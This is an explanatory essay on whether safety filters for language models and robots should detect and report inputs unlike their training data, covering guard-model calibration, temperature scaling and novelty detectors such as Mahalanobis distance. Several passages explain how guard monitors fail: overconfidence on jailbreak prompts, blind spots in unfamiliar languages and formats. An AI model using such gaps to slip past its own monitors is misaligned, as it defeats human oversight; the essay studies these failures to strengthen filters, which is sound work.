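# Should a safety filter detect and report inputs unlike its training data?

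## What a safety filter decides and what thin data means

A safety filter is a component that allows, blocks or replaces what another AI system is about to receive, say or do. It learns from examples, usually ones that people have labelled safe or unsafe. After training, it gives a decision on every input, including inputs that look nothing like those examples, and its decisions on those inputs normally look the same as any others. This raises the question of whether a filter should detect such inputs and report them to someone.

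Safety filters guard two different kinds of system. For language models, the filter is called a guard model, and it classifies the language model's inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe. Meta released an early and much-copied guard model, Llama Guard, in December 2023 (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023). Meta built it by further training the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a language model, on labelled chat. On each run, Llama Guard receives a written list of forbidden categories, the conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's message or the assistant's reply. It answers "safe" or "unsafe", and if the answer is "unsafe", it adds the codes of the categories violated.

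Robot safety filters work on actions. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) divides a filter into three parts. A monitor checks whether a proposed action keeps the robot safe. A fallback policy can keep the robot safe if the proposed action would not, and an intervention scheme substitutes the fallback when the proposed action fails this check. In an example from *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026), the monitor computes how much room a car would have left if it began to brake immediately. If the room left is below a set margin, the filter mixes braking into the driving policy's command.

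An engineer can write a formula for braking distance, but nobody can write one for a Jenga tower, which is one of the robot-arm tasks in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025). The paper starts from a kind of filter that learns a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a compact state and predicts how an action will change it. A second learned function estimates how close the robot will come to failure from the predicted state, even if it does its best from then on. If the estimate keeps the robot more than a small margin away from failure, the filter allows the action. Otherwise, it substitutes the fallback action.

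### From score to verdict

A filter reaches its verdict by computing a score and comparing it with a threshold. A high score means safety in the robot's case but usually means danger in a guard model. The score is partly hidden in guard models because the user sees only a word. *TWGuard* (2026), a case study of guard models adapted to a local language context, recovers the score from the probability that the model assigned to that first word.

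*BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) gives the full decision rule for a guard that screens prompts in Bangla. The classifier spreads probability over several labels, and the guard refuses the prompt if "unsafe" gets 0.43 or more. Otherwise, it computes an uncertainty score, which is one minus the probability of the most likely label, and sends the prompt to review if the score is 0.45 or more. Everything else passes. A prompt with 0.40 on "unsafe" and 0.50 on its most likely label has an uncertainty of 0.50, so it goes to review. The developers also keep a stricter setting that lowers the first threshold to 0.35, and with that setting the same model refuses the same prompt.

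Someone has to choose the filter's threshold, because more data will not determine it. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026), a study of content moderation, calls the right threshold "a contested value judgment", since missing a harmful post lets harm spread and wrongly removing a post is censorship. Two rates describe the effect of a given threshold: recall, the share of harmful inputs that the filter flags, and the false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that it flags.

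The counts below, calculated from percentages in *AgentDoG* (2026), show why one rate is useless without the other. The report, from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, tested filters on 500 transcripts of AI agents at work, and half of the transcripts were unsafe. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a search engine or a file system. Its transcript records the conversation, the tool calls and their results.

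| Filter | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, missed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, passed | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 17 | 233 | 0 | 250 | 6.8% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B), a general chat model | 248 | 2 | 250 | 0 | 99.2% | 100% |
| AgentDoG (4B) | 239 | 11 | 25 | 225 | 95.6% | 10% |

Llama Guard 3, a successor to Meta's first guard model, raised no false alarms but let nearly everything through. The general chat model flagged almost every transcript, good or bad. AgentDoG was far better at telling good transcripts from bad, but its developers generated its training transcripts with the same method as the test, though with different tools, so the test was fairly similar to its training data.

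Even AgentDoG's 10% false positive rate would cause problems in practice. If one transcript in a thousand is harmful, then out of 100,000 transcripts it would catch about 96 of the 100 harmful ones and raise nearly 10,000 false alarms. This is one reason developers often fix a low false positive rate first and then see how much recall they can get. *TWGuard* reports from field deployment that false positives can substantially degrade the user experience and raise maintenance costs.

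### Thin data

A company might put a guard model trained on English chat in front of its chat assistant. If a user then writes in Swahili, the guard still returns "safe" or "unsafe", just as it does for English. It does the same with tool-call transcripts, which it starts to receive when the company connects the assistant to email and a calendar.

The example is realistic. Inan and colleagues state that all their fine-tuning data is in English, and they do not promise adequate performance in other languages. Llama Guard 3 added languages, but Swahili is not among the eight listed on Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard*. In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) tested Llama Guard 3 on conversations in English and ten African languages, including Swahili. They report F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines recall with precision (the share of flagged items that are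 harmful). It was 50.2 in English, 44.5 when the conversation was in an African language and the policy in English, and 37.6 when both were in an African language. Machine translation may account for some of that drop, although the researchers discarded low-scoring translations. One multilingual guard, PolyGuard, improved slightly instead, from 58.3 to 60.9. *AfriGuard*, published in October 2026, still finds higher performance on English than on African-language data, even for classifiers that its researchers fine-tuned for the purpose.

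The guard's training data are thin for both the Swahili message and the transcript. Data are thin for an input when few or no training examples resemble it. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) uses nearly the same words to describe one of the two situations in which a classifier should decline to answer.

The training data that matters here is the labelled safety data, because a guard learns from it to tell harmful inputs from harmless ones. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) also builds this point into its misalignment benchmark, MOOD. The language model underneath a guard is trained on a great deal of text, perhaps including some Swahili, before its safety training. The guard may therefore interpret a Swahili sentence fairly well even if its safety data contains no examples of harmful ones.

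Thin data is also a broader term than the more common out-of-distribution (OOD), which describes inputs drawn from a different source or kind of data than the training set. Swahili is OOD for the English guard, but data can also be thin within English chat. Llama Guard's dataset contains 3,915 prompts about criminal planning and only 89 about suicide and self-harm. Counts per category are a rough guide at best, because thinness depends on whether anything in the data resembles the particular message. Llama Guard separated self-harm prompts from the rest better than it did sexual content (0.84 against 0.69, where 1 is perfect), even though its dataset has three times as many prompts about sex. The test portion had only about twenty self-harm prompts, so I would not rely on that comparison.

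### Three reasons for a doubtful verdict

A filter can also be uncertain about an English message, so uncertainty alone does not show that the training data are thin. Uncertainty has three sources, which need to be distinguished because each requires a different fix.

Sometimes the input is ambiguous in itself. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* lists satire, reclaimed slurs and coded language as material on which human annotators genuinely disagree. If the guard sees a slur and cannot tell whether the speaker belongs to the group it targets, a million more labelled slurs will not help. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey of classifiers that may decline to answer, explain why: where harmful and harmless examples share the same observable features, the features do not determine the answer. Only further facts about the case will do, such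 as who is speaking to whom. (The survey also puts under ambiguity the case where the model is too simple for the true pattern. A better model can cure that one.)

In other cases the message is clear, but the policy doesn't specify how to handle it. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) examined examples on which annotators disagreed, including replies that decline to give a dangerous answer but then show the user how to search for it. Someone with authority over the policy has to decide whether such a reply counts as a refusal. The study separates these cases from disagreements caused by labelling mistakes or by differences in values, for instance over information about sexual behaviour. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026), which tested its approach on Reddit's moderation system, argues that principle-based rules leave some gaps on purpose and often permit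 more than one decision.

The remaining source of uncertainty is thin training data. A Swahili request for help with a bomb is clear to anyone who reads Swahili, and the policy plainly forbids it. The guard is uncertain because it lacks examples, which labelled Swahili messages would provide.

The tool-call transcript is a less clear-cut case. *AgentDoG* attributes the poor results of existing guards on transcripts both to safety policies that do not capture the risks agents create and to training data that consist mostly of single prompts and short dialogues. If the assistant deletes a calendar entry without asking, an English chat guard may have neither a rule nor an example that covers it. Collecting transcripts would supply examples, but the policy would still need a rule.

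Researchers often use a two-way division instead. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) sets out the standard terms. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance or noise in the thing itself, and epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. Ambiguous inputs are mostly aleatoric and thin data mostly epistemic, but silent policies don't clearly fit either category. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) classes them as epistemic. Its moderation system lets a language model answer "yes", "no", "inconclusive evidence", which sends the case to senior reviewers, or "inconclusive definition", which prompts an update of the guidelines or retraining. This is a real advance on a bare score, but none of the four answers is reserved for unfamiliar kinds of content.

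### From signal to action

If the guard's training data are thin for the Swahili message, four things must happen before anyone benefits from that fact, and each can fail even when the others work.

1. The filter registers its ignorance. Some quantity that it computes has to differ between the Swahili message and ordinary English chat.
2. The filter passes the signal on. Mozilla.ai publishes a software wrapper that gives many guard models a common interface. For Llama Guard 3 it returns the verdict and leaves the score empty, so any doubt in the score is lost at this point. The common output format, which Mozilla.ai documents on its page *Types*, has fields for a score, an explanation and the violated categories. It has no dedicated field for unfamiliarity, although a free-form field could carry one.
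3. The receiver reads the signal correctly. Pydantic's *Input, Output & Tool Guardrails* documents a trap in a framework for building agents. The framework expects a guard to return true, false or a special result object. If a guard returns the word "unsafe" instead, the software treats the text as true and lets the message through, with a warning to the developer. A guard that returned "unfamiliar" would fare no better. Pydantic plans to turn the warning into an error.
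4. The receiver acts on it. Seo and colleagues point out that detecting an unfamiliar situation does not give a robot anything safe to do about it. The company's guard has the same problem if its warning lands with a reviewer who reads no Swahili.

The receiver may be a larger model, a human reviewer, the operator or the user. In a robot, it is normally the controller itself, so the second and third steps are short. A filter can also act on its own signal by abstaining, or refusing to give a verdict.

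### The argument in four premises

The case for a filter that detects and reports unfamiliar inputs rests on four claims:

1. Filters err more where data are thin.
2. They can recognise such inputs.
3. Receivers decide better with the signal than without it.
4. The gain outweighs the false alarms and the exposure.

The first claim compares how one filter performs on different inputs at the same threshold. It covers both kinds of error, so a filter that blocks harmless Swahili greetings supports it as much as one that lets Swahili threats through. Lower scores on a Swahili test set would not support it if the Swahili questions were harder or badly translated.

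The second claim concerns the first of the four steps. Anyone who expects Swahili inputs can spot them with a language detector, but the claim also covers inputs that nobody anticipated. Spotting those requires a novelty detector, which scores how unlike the training data an input is, whether or not the input is harmful.

A test of the third claim should compare the same receiver with and without the warning. If a larger model judges the Swahili message the same way in both cases, whether correctly or incorrectly, the warning doesn't help. To be useful, the warning must improve more decisions than it worsens.

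The fourth claim concerns the harms of acting on or reporting unfamiliar inputs. Most people who write to an assistant in Swahili want nothing harmful, and a system that delays or blocks them for being unfamiliar treats them worse than English speakers. Another harm is exposure, the risk that the signal helps an attacker by showing which inputs the guard cannot judge. That risk depends heavily on who receives the report. A note in the operator's private log reveals much less than a message on the sender's screen, so detecting unfamiliar inputs could be justified even where announcing them to users is not.

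## Whether the filter's own confidence reveals its ignorance

A guard model already computes a probability for every verdict. If that probability dropped on inputs with few similar training examples, the receiver could use it to identify those inputs without a separate novelty detector. This is the simplest form of the second claim. Testing it also gives evidence on the first claim, that filters err more on such inputs.

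### From two tokens to a probability

Before a guard model writes "safe" or "unsafe", the network assigns a raw score, called a logit, to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, keep only the logits of the two verdict tokens and rescale them into probabilities that add up to one. If u is the logit of "unsafe" and s the logit of "safe", then

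p(unsafe) = e^u / (e^u + e^s)

With logits u = 3 and s = 1, "unsafe" gets a probability of 0.88. The confidence in a verdict is the larger of the two probabilities, so it never falls below 0.5. It depends only on the gap between the logits. If both logits were very low because nothing in training resembled the message, but they still differed by two, the confidence would again be 0.88.

Liu and colleagues also gave three versions of Llama Guard harmful prompts, each followed by a blank reply, and asked them to classify the reply. A blank reply cannot be unsafe, yet Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" an average probability of only 16.4%. The average was 62.9% when the prompts were harmless, so the prompt affected a verdict that should have depended on the reply.

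### Calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts verdicts into bins by confidence, compares accuracy with average confidence in each bin, and adds up the gaps, weighted by the size of the bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a guard gives 100 verdicts at 0.95 confidence and 80 are correct. The gap is 0.15, so if there are no other verdicts, the ECE is also 0.15, or 15 points. If the guard gives another 100 verdicts at 0.60 confidence and 60 are correct, the gap in that bin is zero, and the ECE over all 200 falls to 7.5 points.

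A low ECE does not make confidence useful for finding mistakes. If a guard gave every verdict a confidence of 0.80 and was right 80% of the time, its ECE would be zero, but a reviewer couldn't tell which verdicts to check. Confidence scores help a reviewer find mistakes only if they rank wrong verdicts below right ones.

### Nine guards on twelve datasets

Liu and colleagues measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of nine open guard models on twelve datasets. The lowest average was 14.4 points on prompts, for WildGuard, and 11.4 on replies, for MD-Judge. The first Llama Guard averaged 28.5 on prompts. Errors also varied widely between datasets. WildGuard's was 4.4 points on a set of 100 hand-written harmful prompts and 33.8 on OpenAI's moderation data.

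Six of the nine guards tended to be overconfident, and several of them gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence. The Llama Guard family's mistakes were mostly failures to flag harmful content. On WildGuard's test prompts, the first Llama Guard missed 60.9% of the harmful ones and flagged 2.4% of the harmless ones, so its "safe" verdicts deserved more distrust than its "unsafe" ones, even when it was confident.

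Jailbreak prompts, which attackers write to get past safety measures, are a harder case because they often look very different from normal requests. The table compares each guard's ECE on jailbreak prompts with its ECE on plain harmful requests. Both sets come from the HarmBench benchmark, but they do not contain the same requests.

| Guard | ECE, plain harmful requests | ECE, jailbreak prompts |
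|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 68.1 | 69.3 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 30.3 | 59.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8.8 | 46.2 |
| WildGuard | 6.3 | 34.9 |
| Aegis Defensive | 50.5 | 40.4 |
| Aegis Permissive | 59.4 | 54.4 |

Three guards got much worse. Two got somewhat better, from a bad start.

ECE does not show whether confidence was too high or too low. But confidence never falls below 0.5, so underconfidence alone cannot produce an ECE above 50 points. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 2 and Aegis Permissive all exceeded 50 points on jailbreaks, so they must have been overconfident on at least some of them.

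By contrast, most of WildGuard's 34.9-point ECE on the jailbreak prompts must come from correct verdicts with low confidence. Its F1 on those prompts was 92.8, so at most about 13 in 100 verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence cannot add more to the ECE than the share of wrong verdicts. Underconfidence is better than overconfidence here, since a receiver would at least see some doubt about strange inputs.

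### Guards and general models on the same items

In *Safety-Flag*, a study from the Illinois Institute of Technology, Hu (2026) ran four guards and six general language models on the same English test items, about 200 from each of seven benchmarks. Roughly half the items were harmful. The general models chose between two lettered options, flag or do not flag, and Hu computed their confidence from the probabilities of the two letters. The table omits one benchmark, on everyday morality, because content guards are not meant for that task.

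| System | Harmless, flagged | Harmful, missed | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| General models (mean) | 32.9% | 18.2% | 20.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 4.8% | 34.5% | 15.5 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 13.1% | 10.9% | 9.2 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 3.8% | 50.2% | 17.8 |
| Aegis (7B) | 18.7% | 16.7% | 7.6 |

The guards were better calibrated than the general models and raised fewer false alarms. WildGuard and Aegis scored somewhat better because their training data overlap with the benchmarks that share their names. Where Hu knew of no such overlap, the guards' expected calibration error averaged 13 points.

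ShieldGemma missed half of the harmful items, including most of those in BeaverTails. Its policy covers only four types of harm and BeaverTails has fourteen, so some of these misses are due to gaps in the policy rather than a lack of training examples. Its confidence was still a poor guide to whether it was right. Its expected calibration error was the highest of the four guards and not far below the average for general models.

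The general models erred in opposite directions. Across all seven benchmarks, Llama 3.1 (8B) flagged 85% of the harmless items, while OLMo 2 (7B) missed 54% of the harmful ones. Yet OLMo had the lowest ECE of the five models Hu ranked, at 12.7 points, so a company choosing by calibration alone would have picked the model that missed the most harmful items. The layout of the question also mattered a lot. When Hu swapped the letters of the two options, OLMo went from missing 80% of the immoral actions in the morality benchmark to flagging 73% of the acceptable ones.

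The general models' confidence did help identify their mistakes. When Hu removed the least confident half of the verdicts, the average error rate on the rest fell from 26% to 15%, and every model improved. The models' own ratings of their confidence, from one to ten, were better calibrated but coarser, and they were less useful for separating mistakes from correct verdicts.

### What happens when the format changes

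Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UniGuard*, give the clearest test of thin data. They started with Qwen3Guard (0.6B), a small guard for single prompts and replies. On eight tests in those familiar formats, its F1 was between 66 and 86 and its ECE between 2 and 9 points. They then tried it on three unfamiliar ones:

- On logs of AI agents at work, F1 was 9.8 and ECE 49.2.
- On a test of whether behaviour violated a written policy, F1 was 4.3 and ECE 41.4.
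- On policies that users had defined, F1 was 56.7 and ECE 39.5.

Harder tests could also explain the drop, but Pham and colleagues trained the model further on 1,000 safety cases, with versions of each as prompts, replies, conversations and agent logs. Ordinary training on this data raised F1 to 46.7, 55.0 and 65.5 on the three tests, and adding two training objectives raised it to 66.4, 64.8 and 74.9. The model did much better with suitable examples and no increase in size, which is good evidence for the first premise.

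The same results also count against the simple form of the second. An ECE above 40 with an F1 below 10 suggests that a guard is making mistakes confidently, and Pham and colleagues warn that when the format changes, a guard is most likely to be wrong when it is most confident. The Swahili speaker's guard could fail in the same way, and its score would not alert the company.

### Why temperature scaling does not help with this

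Temperature scaling is the standard fix for overconfidence. It divides both logits by a number T before computing the probability. A T above 1 moves every probability closer to 0.5. Engineers choose the T that best fits a set of labelled examples.

Suppose a Swahili message has a gap of 4 between its logits and an ambiguous English message has a gap of 2. Their confidences are 0.98 and 0.88. With T = 2, these fall to 0.88 and 0.73, which may be closer to the guard's real accuracy. The Swahili message still has the higher confidence. No value of T can change that, because dividing both gaps by the same positive number preserves their order. Afrin and Shihab (2026) state more generally, in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, that any correction that always maps a higher score to a higher score preserves the ranking.

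Temperature scaling therefore helps when a system compares confidence with a fixed threshold, such as when deciding which cases to send to a larger model. It doesn't help a reviewer who starts with the least confident cases, because it leaves the cases in the same order. Changing the order requires another signal, such as the output of the separate model that *CorrectGuard* (2026) uses to predict a guard's mistakes.

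Temperature scaling can correct average confidence very well. Hu fitted temperatures between 2.7 and 9.0 and cut the general models' expected calibration error (ECE) by a factor of 2.8 to 6. For Llama 3.1, it fell from 36.8 to 11.8 points. But Hu fitted each temperature on one half of the pooled test items and measured the result on the other half, so the correction wasn't tested on a new kind of input.

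Liu and colleagues fitted the temperature on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, many of them harmless requests that sound dangerous, and applied it to the other datasets. For five of the six guards that handle prompts, average ECE changed by less than one point. They then refitted the temperature for the three Llama Guards on 100 examples from the same source as one of the test sets. For the first Llama Guard's prompt verdicts, the XSTest temperature had lowered ECE from 28.6 to 26.0, and the new one lowered it to 19.9. For Llama Guard 3's verdicts on replies, the XSTest temperature had raised ECE from 11.1 to 13.0, and the new one lowered it to 8.6.

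The paper also tested contextual calibration, which needs no labelled examples. This method gives the guard a blank input, records the probabilities it assigns to "safe" and "unsafe", and divides the probabilities for every later input by them. WildGuard gives a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the method multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by about 200. A message with a 1% probability of being unsafe rises to 67%, which changes the verdict from safe to unsafe.

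This lowered average ECE on prompts for five of the six guards, mostly by a small amount. On jailbreaks, it lowered Llama Guard 3's ECE from 46.2 to 36.3, while temperature scaling lowered it only to 44.5. But it raised WildGuard's average ECE on ordinary prompts from 14.4 to 24.1. WildGuard's error fell almost to zero on datasets that contain only harmful prompts, but rose to 58.7 on OpenAI's mostly harmless data. On replies, the method worsened calibration for seven of the nine guards.

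### Corrections on unfamiliar data

A correction may not carry over to new data because accuracy on familiar data doesn't determine accuracy elsewhere. Suppose a guard's confidence is 0.9 on a batch of Swahili messages. It might be right on 90% of them or on 40%, and without labels the messages and scores would look the same either way. Any corrected confidence will therefore be at least 25 points off in one of the two cases. Afrin and Shihab prove that, without further assumptions, labelled familiar data and unlabelled new data cannot guarantee calibration on the new data.

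A few labels from the new domain can help a lot. Afrin and Shihab tested language models that grade other models' answers across eight kinds of task. Temperature scaling had a harm rate of 0.09 when fitted on 16 labels from the new task. Platt scaling, a similar method that also fits a constant shift, had a rate of 0.34 when fitted on the old task.

The problem predates guard models. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, built a large benchmark to study how changes in the data affect accuracy and calibration. On image models, *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that corrections help under mild changes but can leave calibration worse than no correction under severe ones. Pham and colleagues had better results with temperature scaling, which lowered the ECE of their retrained guard on the three unfamiliar tests from 25–38 points to 12–22, though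 that is still poor.

Unfamiliar inputs can also make a filter underconfident about harm. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, trained a Polish safety classifier mostly on statements and tested it on commands such as "Devise a strategy...". Its probabilities for real harms fell sharply, although it still ranked the prompts well. Fitting new temperatures recovered the loss, but Platt scaling did not. However, 97% of the test prompts concerned crime, and thresholds fitted on them flagged every safe text as crime, so labels from the new domain have to include harmless examples too.

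Training a guard differently can also make its confidence more accurate. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Reconstructed* that guards become overconfident because they learn to predict a single verdict token, which they can do from one telling fragment of the prompt. In their tests, a phrase such as "credit card details" could make other guards nearly certain regardless of the rest of the prompt. Their guard hides words in the message and compares how well it can reconstruct them under the label "safe" and under the label "unsafe". Its average ECE was 8.8 points, compared with 13.8 for Qwen3Guard.

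Its score is still a difference, the log-likelihood of the text under one label minus that under the other. A message that is very improbable under both labels can get the same score as an ordinary one. Lek and colleagues add a training term that rewards good reconstruction in absolute terms, but the verdict uses only the difference. The subtraction removes the information about how improbable the message was, which a novelty detector would need.

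## Measuring distance from the training data

An engineer can set a novelty detector's threshold using only familiar data. Feng and colleagues describe setting it so that only 1% of familiar safe conversations score above it. The detector might then catch messages in Swahili even if the engineer had no Swahili examples when building it. Feng and colleagues found that adding novelty detectors to a guard modestly raised its recall on unforeseen failures.

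### Perplexity

The simplest score for text is perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts the message. The model reads the message from left to right and assigns a probability to each token before seeing it. For a message of n tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens) )

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20, and it rises to 500 if each probability falls to 1/500. Engineers first train the model further on safe conversations so that the score reflects the safety data.

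But a model that read plenty of Swahili before that training can still give a Swahili message a low perplexity. One remedy is to run the original model as well and compare the two perplexities. If the further training did not make the message easier to predict, the safety data probably contain little like it. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Typical*, consider that such comparisons require too much computation, since every message has to pass through two models.

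### Mahalanobis distance

Each layer of a network produces a long list of numbers, called activations or features, when it processes a message. These numbers can serve as the coordinates of a point, and messages that the network processes similarly tend to lie close together. A detector can measure how far a new message's point lies from the training points. Ordinary distance works poorly if the training points spread much more in some directions than in others.

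Suppose there are two features that vary independently, and the training points form a bell-shaped cloud around (0,0) with a standard deviation of 3 horizontally and 1 vertically. The points (3,0) and (0,3) are both at an ordinary distance of 3 from the centre, but (0,3) is much more unusual. About a third of the training points lie at least as far out horizontally as (3,0), while only about one in 370 lies at least as far out vertically as (0,3).

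Mahalanobis distance accounts for this by measuring in standard deviations:

D(z) = √( (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) )

Here z is the new point, μ is the mean of the training points, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. In the example, the formula reduces to D² = x²/9 + y²/1, so the point (3,0) has a distance of 1 and the point (0,3) has a distance of 3. Many papers leave out the square root, which would give 1 and 9 here and the same ranking.

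*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) presented a widely used distance measure for classifiers. The method computes a mean for each class and one shared covariance matrix, then uses them to measure an input's distance to the nearest mean. It does this at every layer and combines the results. In a guard model, the classes would be "safe" and "unsafe", so a message far from both means would be detectable even if the gap between its two logits looked ordinary.

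The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a random unfamiliar input as stranger than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. When Ganguly and colleagues separated toxic from safe text by distance from the safe examples, ordinary distance gave an AUROC of 0.733 and Mahalanobis distance gave 0.944.

### Nearest neighbours and ensembles

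A mean and a covariance matrix describe a single cluster, but real data may form several. If a guard's safe examples were all recipes or computer code, they would form two clusters, with their mean in the empty space between. A message at that mean would have a Mahalanobis distance of zero, although nothing in the training data resembled it.

Nearest-neighbour detectors avoid this problem because they make no assumption about the shape of the data. The method in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) has three steps:

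1. Rescale each list of features to length one.
2. Measure the distance from the new input to every training example.
3. Sort the distances and use the k-th smallest as the score.

A k above 1 prevents one stray training example from making an input look familiar. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes how to set the threshold by computing the same score for each reference example and sorting the results. With 1,000 reference examples and a tolerated error of 5%, the threshold is the 950th score. The detector has to store and search the training features, whereas Mahalanobis distance needs only the means and one matrix.

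An ensemble takes a different approach. Engineers train several guards on the same data from different random starting points. Where examples are plentiful, the data push the guards towards the same answer. Where they are thin, each guard extrapolates in its own way and the answers may diverge. The standard measure of this is

disagreement = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

H is entropy, which for two options is 1 bit when they are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. Suppose two guards both give an ambiguous slur a 0.5 probability of being unsafe. The average prediction and each guard's own prediction all have an entropy of 1 bit, so the disagreement is 0. Now suppose they give a Swahili message probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. The average is again 0.5, but each guard's own entropy is only 0.08 bits, so the disagreement is 0.92 bits. The measure can therefore distinguish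 ambiguity from a lack of similar training data, which a single probability cannot do. It fails if the guards extrapolate in the same way, as they might if they all started from the same language model. Robot filters can use the same idea with an ensemble of world models.

### The likelihood paradox

Using perplexity to measure distance assumes that a model fitted to the training data will assign low probability to inputs unlike that data. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, showed that this assumption can fail badly. They trained Glow, a model that learns a probability density over images, on one collection and used it to score images from another. The table gives the average number of bits per pixel value needed to encode an image with the model. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood.

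| Glow trained on | Its own test images | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST, handwritten digits) |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN, house numbers) |

The foreign images had higher likelihoods in both cases. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a gap of 1.075 bits per value means the model assigns a typical house number about 2^3300 times the density of a typical familiar photo. The whole distribution of scores had shifted, so the gap was not caused by a few odd images. Two other kinds of generative model behaved the same way. However, a Glow model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to the animals and vehicles than to the house numbers.

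In a simplified version of Glow, the researchers could explain the gap by the means and variances of the two image collections. The house-number images have a similar average to the CIFAR-10 photos but vary less, so they sit near the middle of the training data. In the two-dimensional example, a tight clump of new points around (0,0) would likewise get smaller distances than most of the training points. The same can happen with text. If a message repeats one greeting two hundred times, a language model soon predicts each repetition almost perfectly, so the perplexity is very low even if no such message appears in the training data.

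### Testing typicality instead

The most likely single outcome can still be strange. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time and someone tosses it 1,000 times. The most likely sequence is 1,000 heads, but the tosses will almost always include between 70 and 130 tails, because vastly more sequences have that many tails than have few or none. A run of 1,000 heads would be good evidence that someone had swapped the coin.

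Information theory makes this precise with the typical set. An outcome with probability p has a surprise of −log p, and the average surprise is the entropy. The typical set contains the outcomes whose surprise is close to the entropy. For the coin, the entropy is 469 bits, but 1,000 heads has a surprise of only 152 bits, so it falls well outside the set. A bell-shaped cloud of points in many dimensions is similar. With d independent features, nearly all the points lie in a thin shell about √d standard deviations from the centre, although the density is highest at the centre. Ganguly and colleagues found this shape in the embeddings (lists of features that represent a text's meaning) of 10,000 safe prompts.

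Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned the idea into a test that flags inputs for being too likely as well as too unlikely. For a batch of M inputs, it computes

gap = | (1/M) × Σ −log p(x) − H |

where H is the average surprise of the training data. To set the threshold, the researchers drew many batches of the same size from held-out familiar images and chose a value that about 99% of them stayed below.

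With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and all batches of ten. It flagged about 1% of familiar batches. It did much worse on CIFAR-100, a collection of similar photos, flagging only about 20% of batches even with 150 images in each. When the researchers trained Glow on celebrity faces, the CIFAR photos had almost exactly the same average surprise as the faces, so no threshold could separate them.

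Needing batches is a serious limitation for a guard, which has to judge one message at a time. A batch test might show that a whole day's traffic had changed, but one Swahili message among a hundred English ones would barely affect the average.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) adds that what counts as typical depends on what one measures. The centre of a high-dimensional cloud is very atypical if one measures distance from the centre, but perfectly typical if one measures the average of the coordinates, which should be near zero. Plain density has a similar weakness. Suppose a collection is half dogs and half cats, with 1,000 breeds of dog and ten of cat. A model that learns the frequency of every breed will assign each dog a probability a hundred times lower than each cat, though both animals are familiar. Someone has to decide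 which differences matter, because familiar data cannot determine that.

### The wrong-question objection

Li and colleagues argue mainly against detectors that use a classifier's features or confidence. A classifier learns whatever features separate its training classes, and its training doesn't require it to learn any others. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs may confidently label an airplane a cat if the airplane shares a feature that distinguishes cats from dogs. These detectors can show that an input's features are unusual or that its label is uncertain, but neither shows that the input came from outside the training distribution.

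In one test, an image classifier trained on airplanes, cats and trucks reached 95% accuracy. When it was then shown dogs, their features overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. A safety filter trained on English could fail in the same way, because separating threats from harmless chat doesn't require it to represent which language a message is in. If its features placed a Swahili bomb request among harmless small talk, the verdict and the novelty score would both be wrong, because both depend on those features.

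To measure how much of the error comes from the features themselves, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on both familiar and foreign images, which a real detector could not do. They count what it could not separate as irreducible error, though a non-linear classifier might recover some of it. Mahalanobis distance also lost accuracy because it included feature directions irrelevant to the difference between familiar and foreign images. Choosing the best directions with knowledge of the foreign images raised AUROC by more than ten points on average. But the best directions for one foreign collection made detection worse on others, so an engineer who does not know which foreign images to expect cannot choose them in advance.

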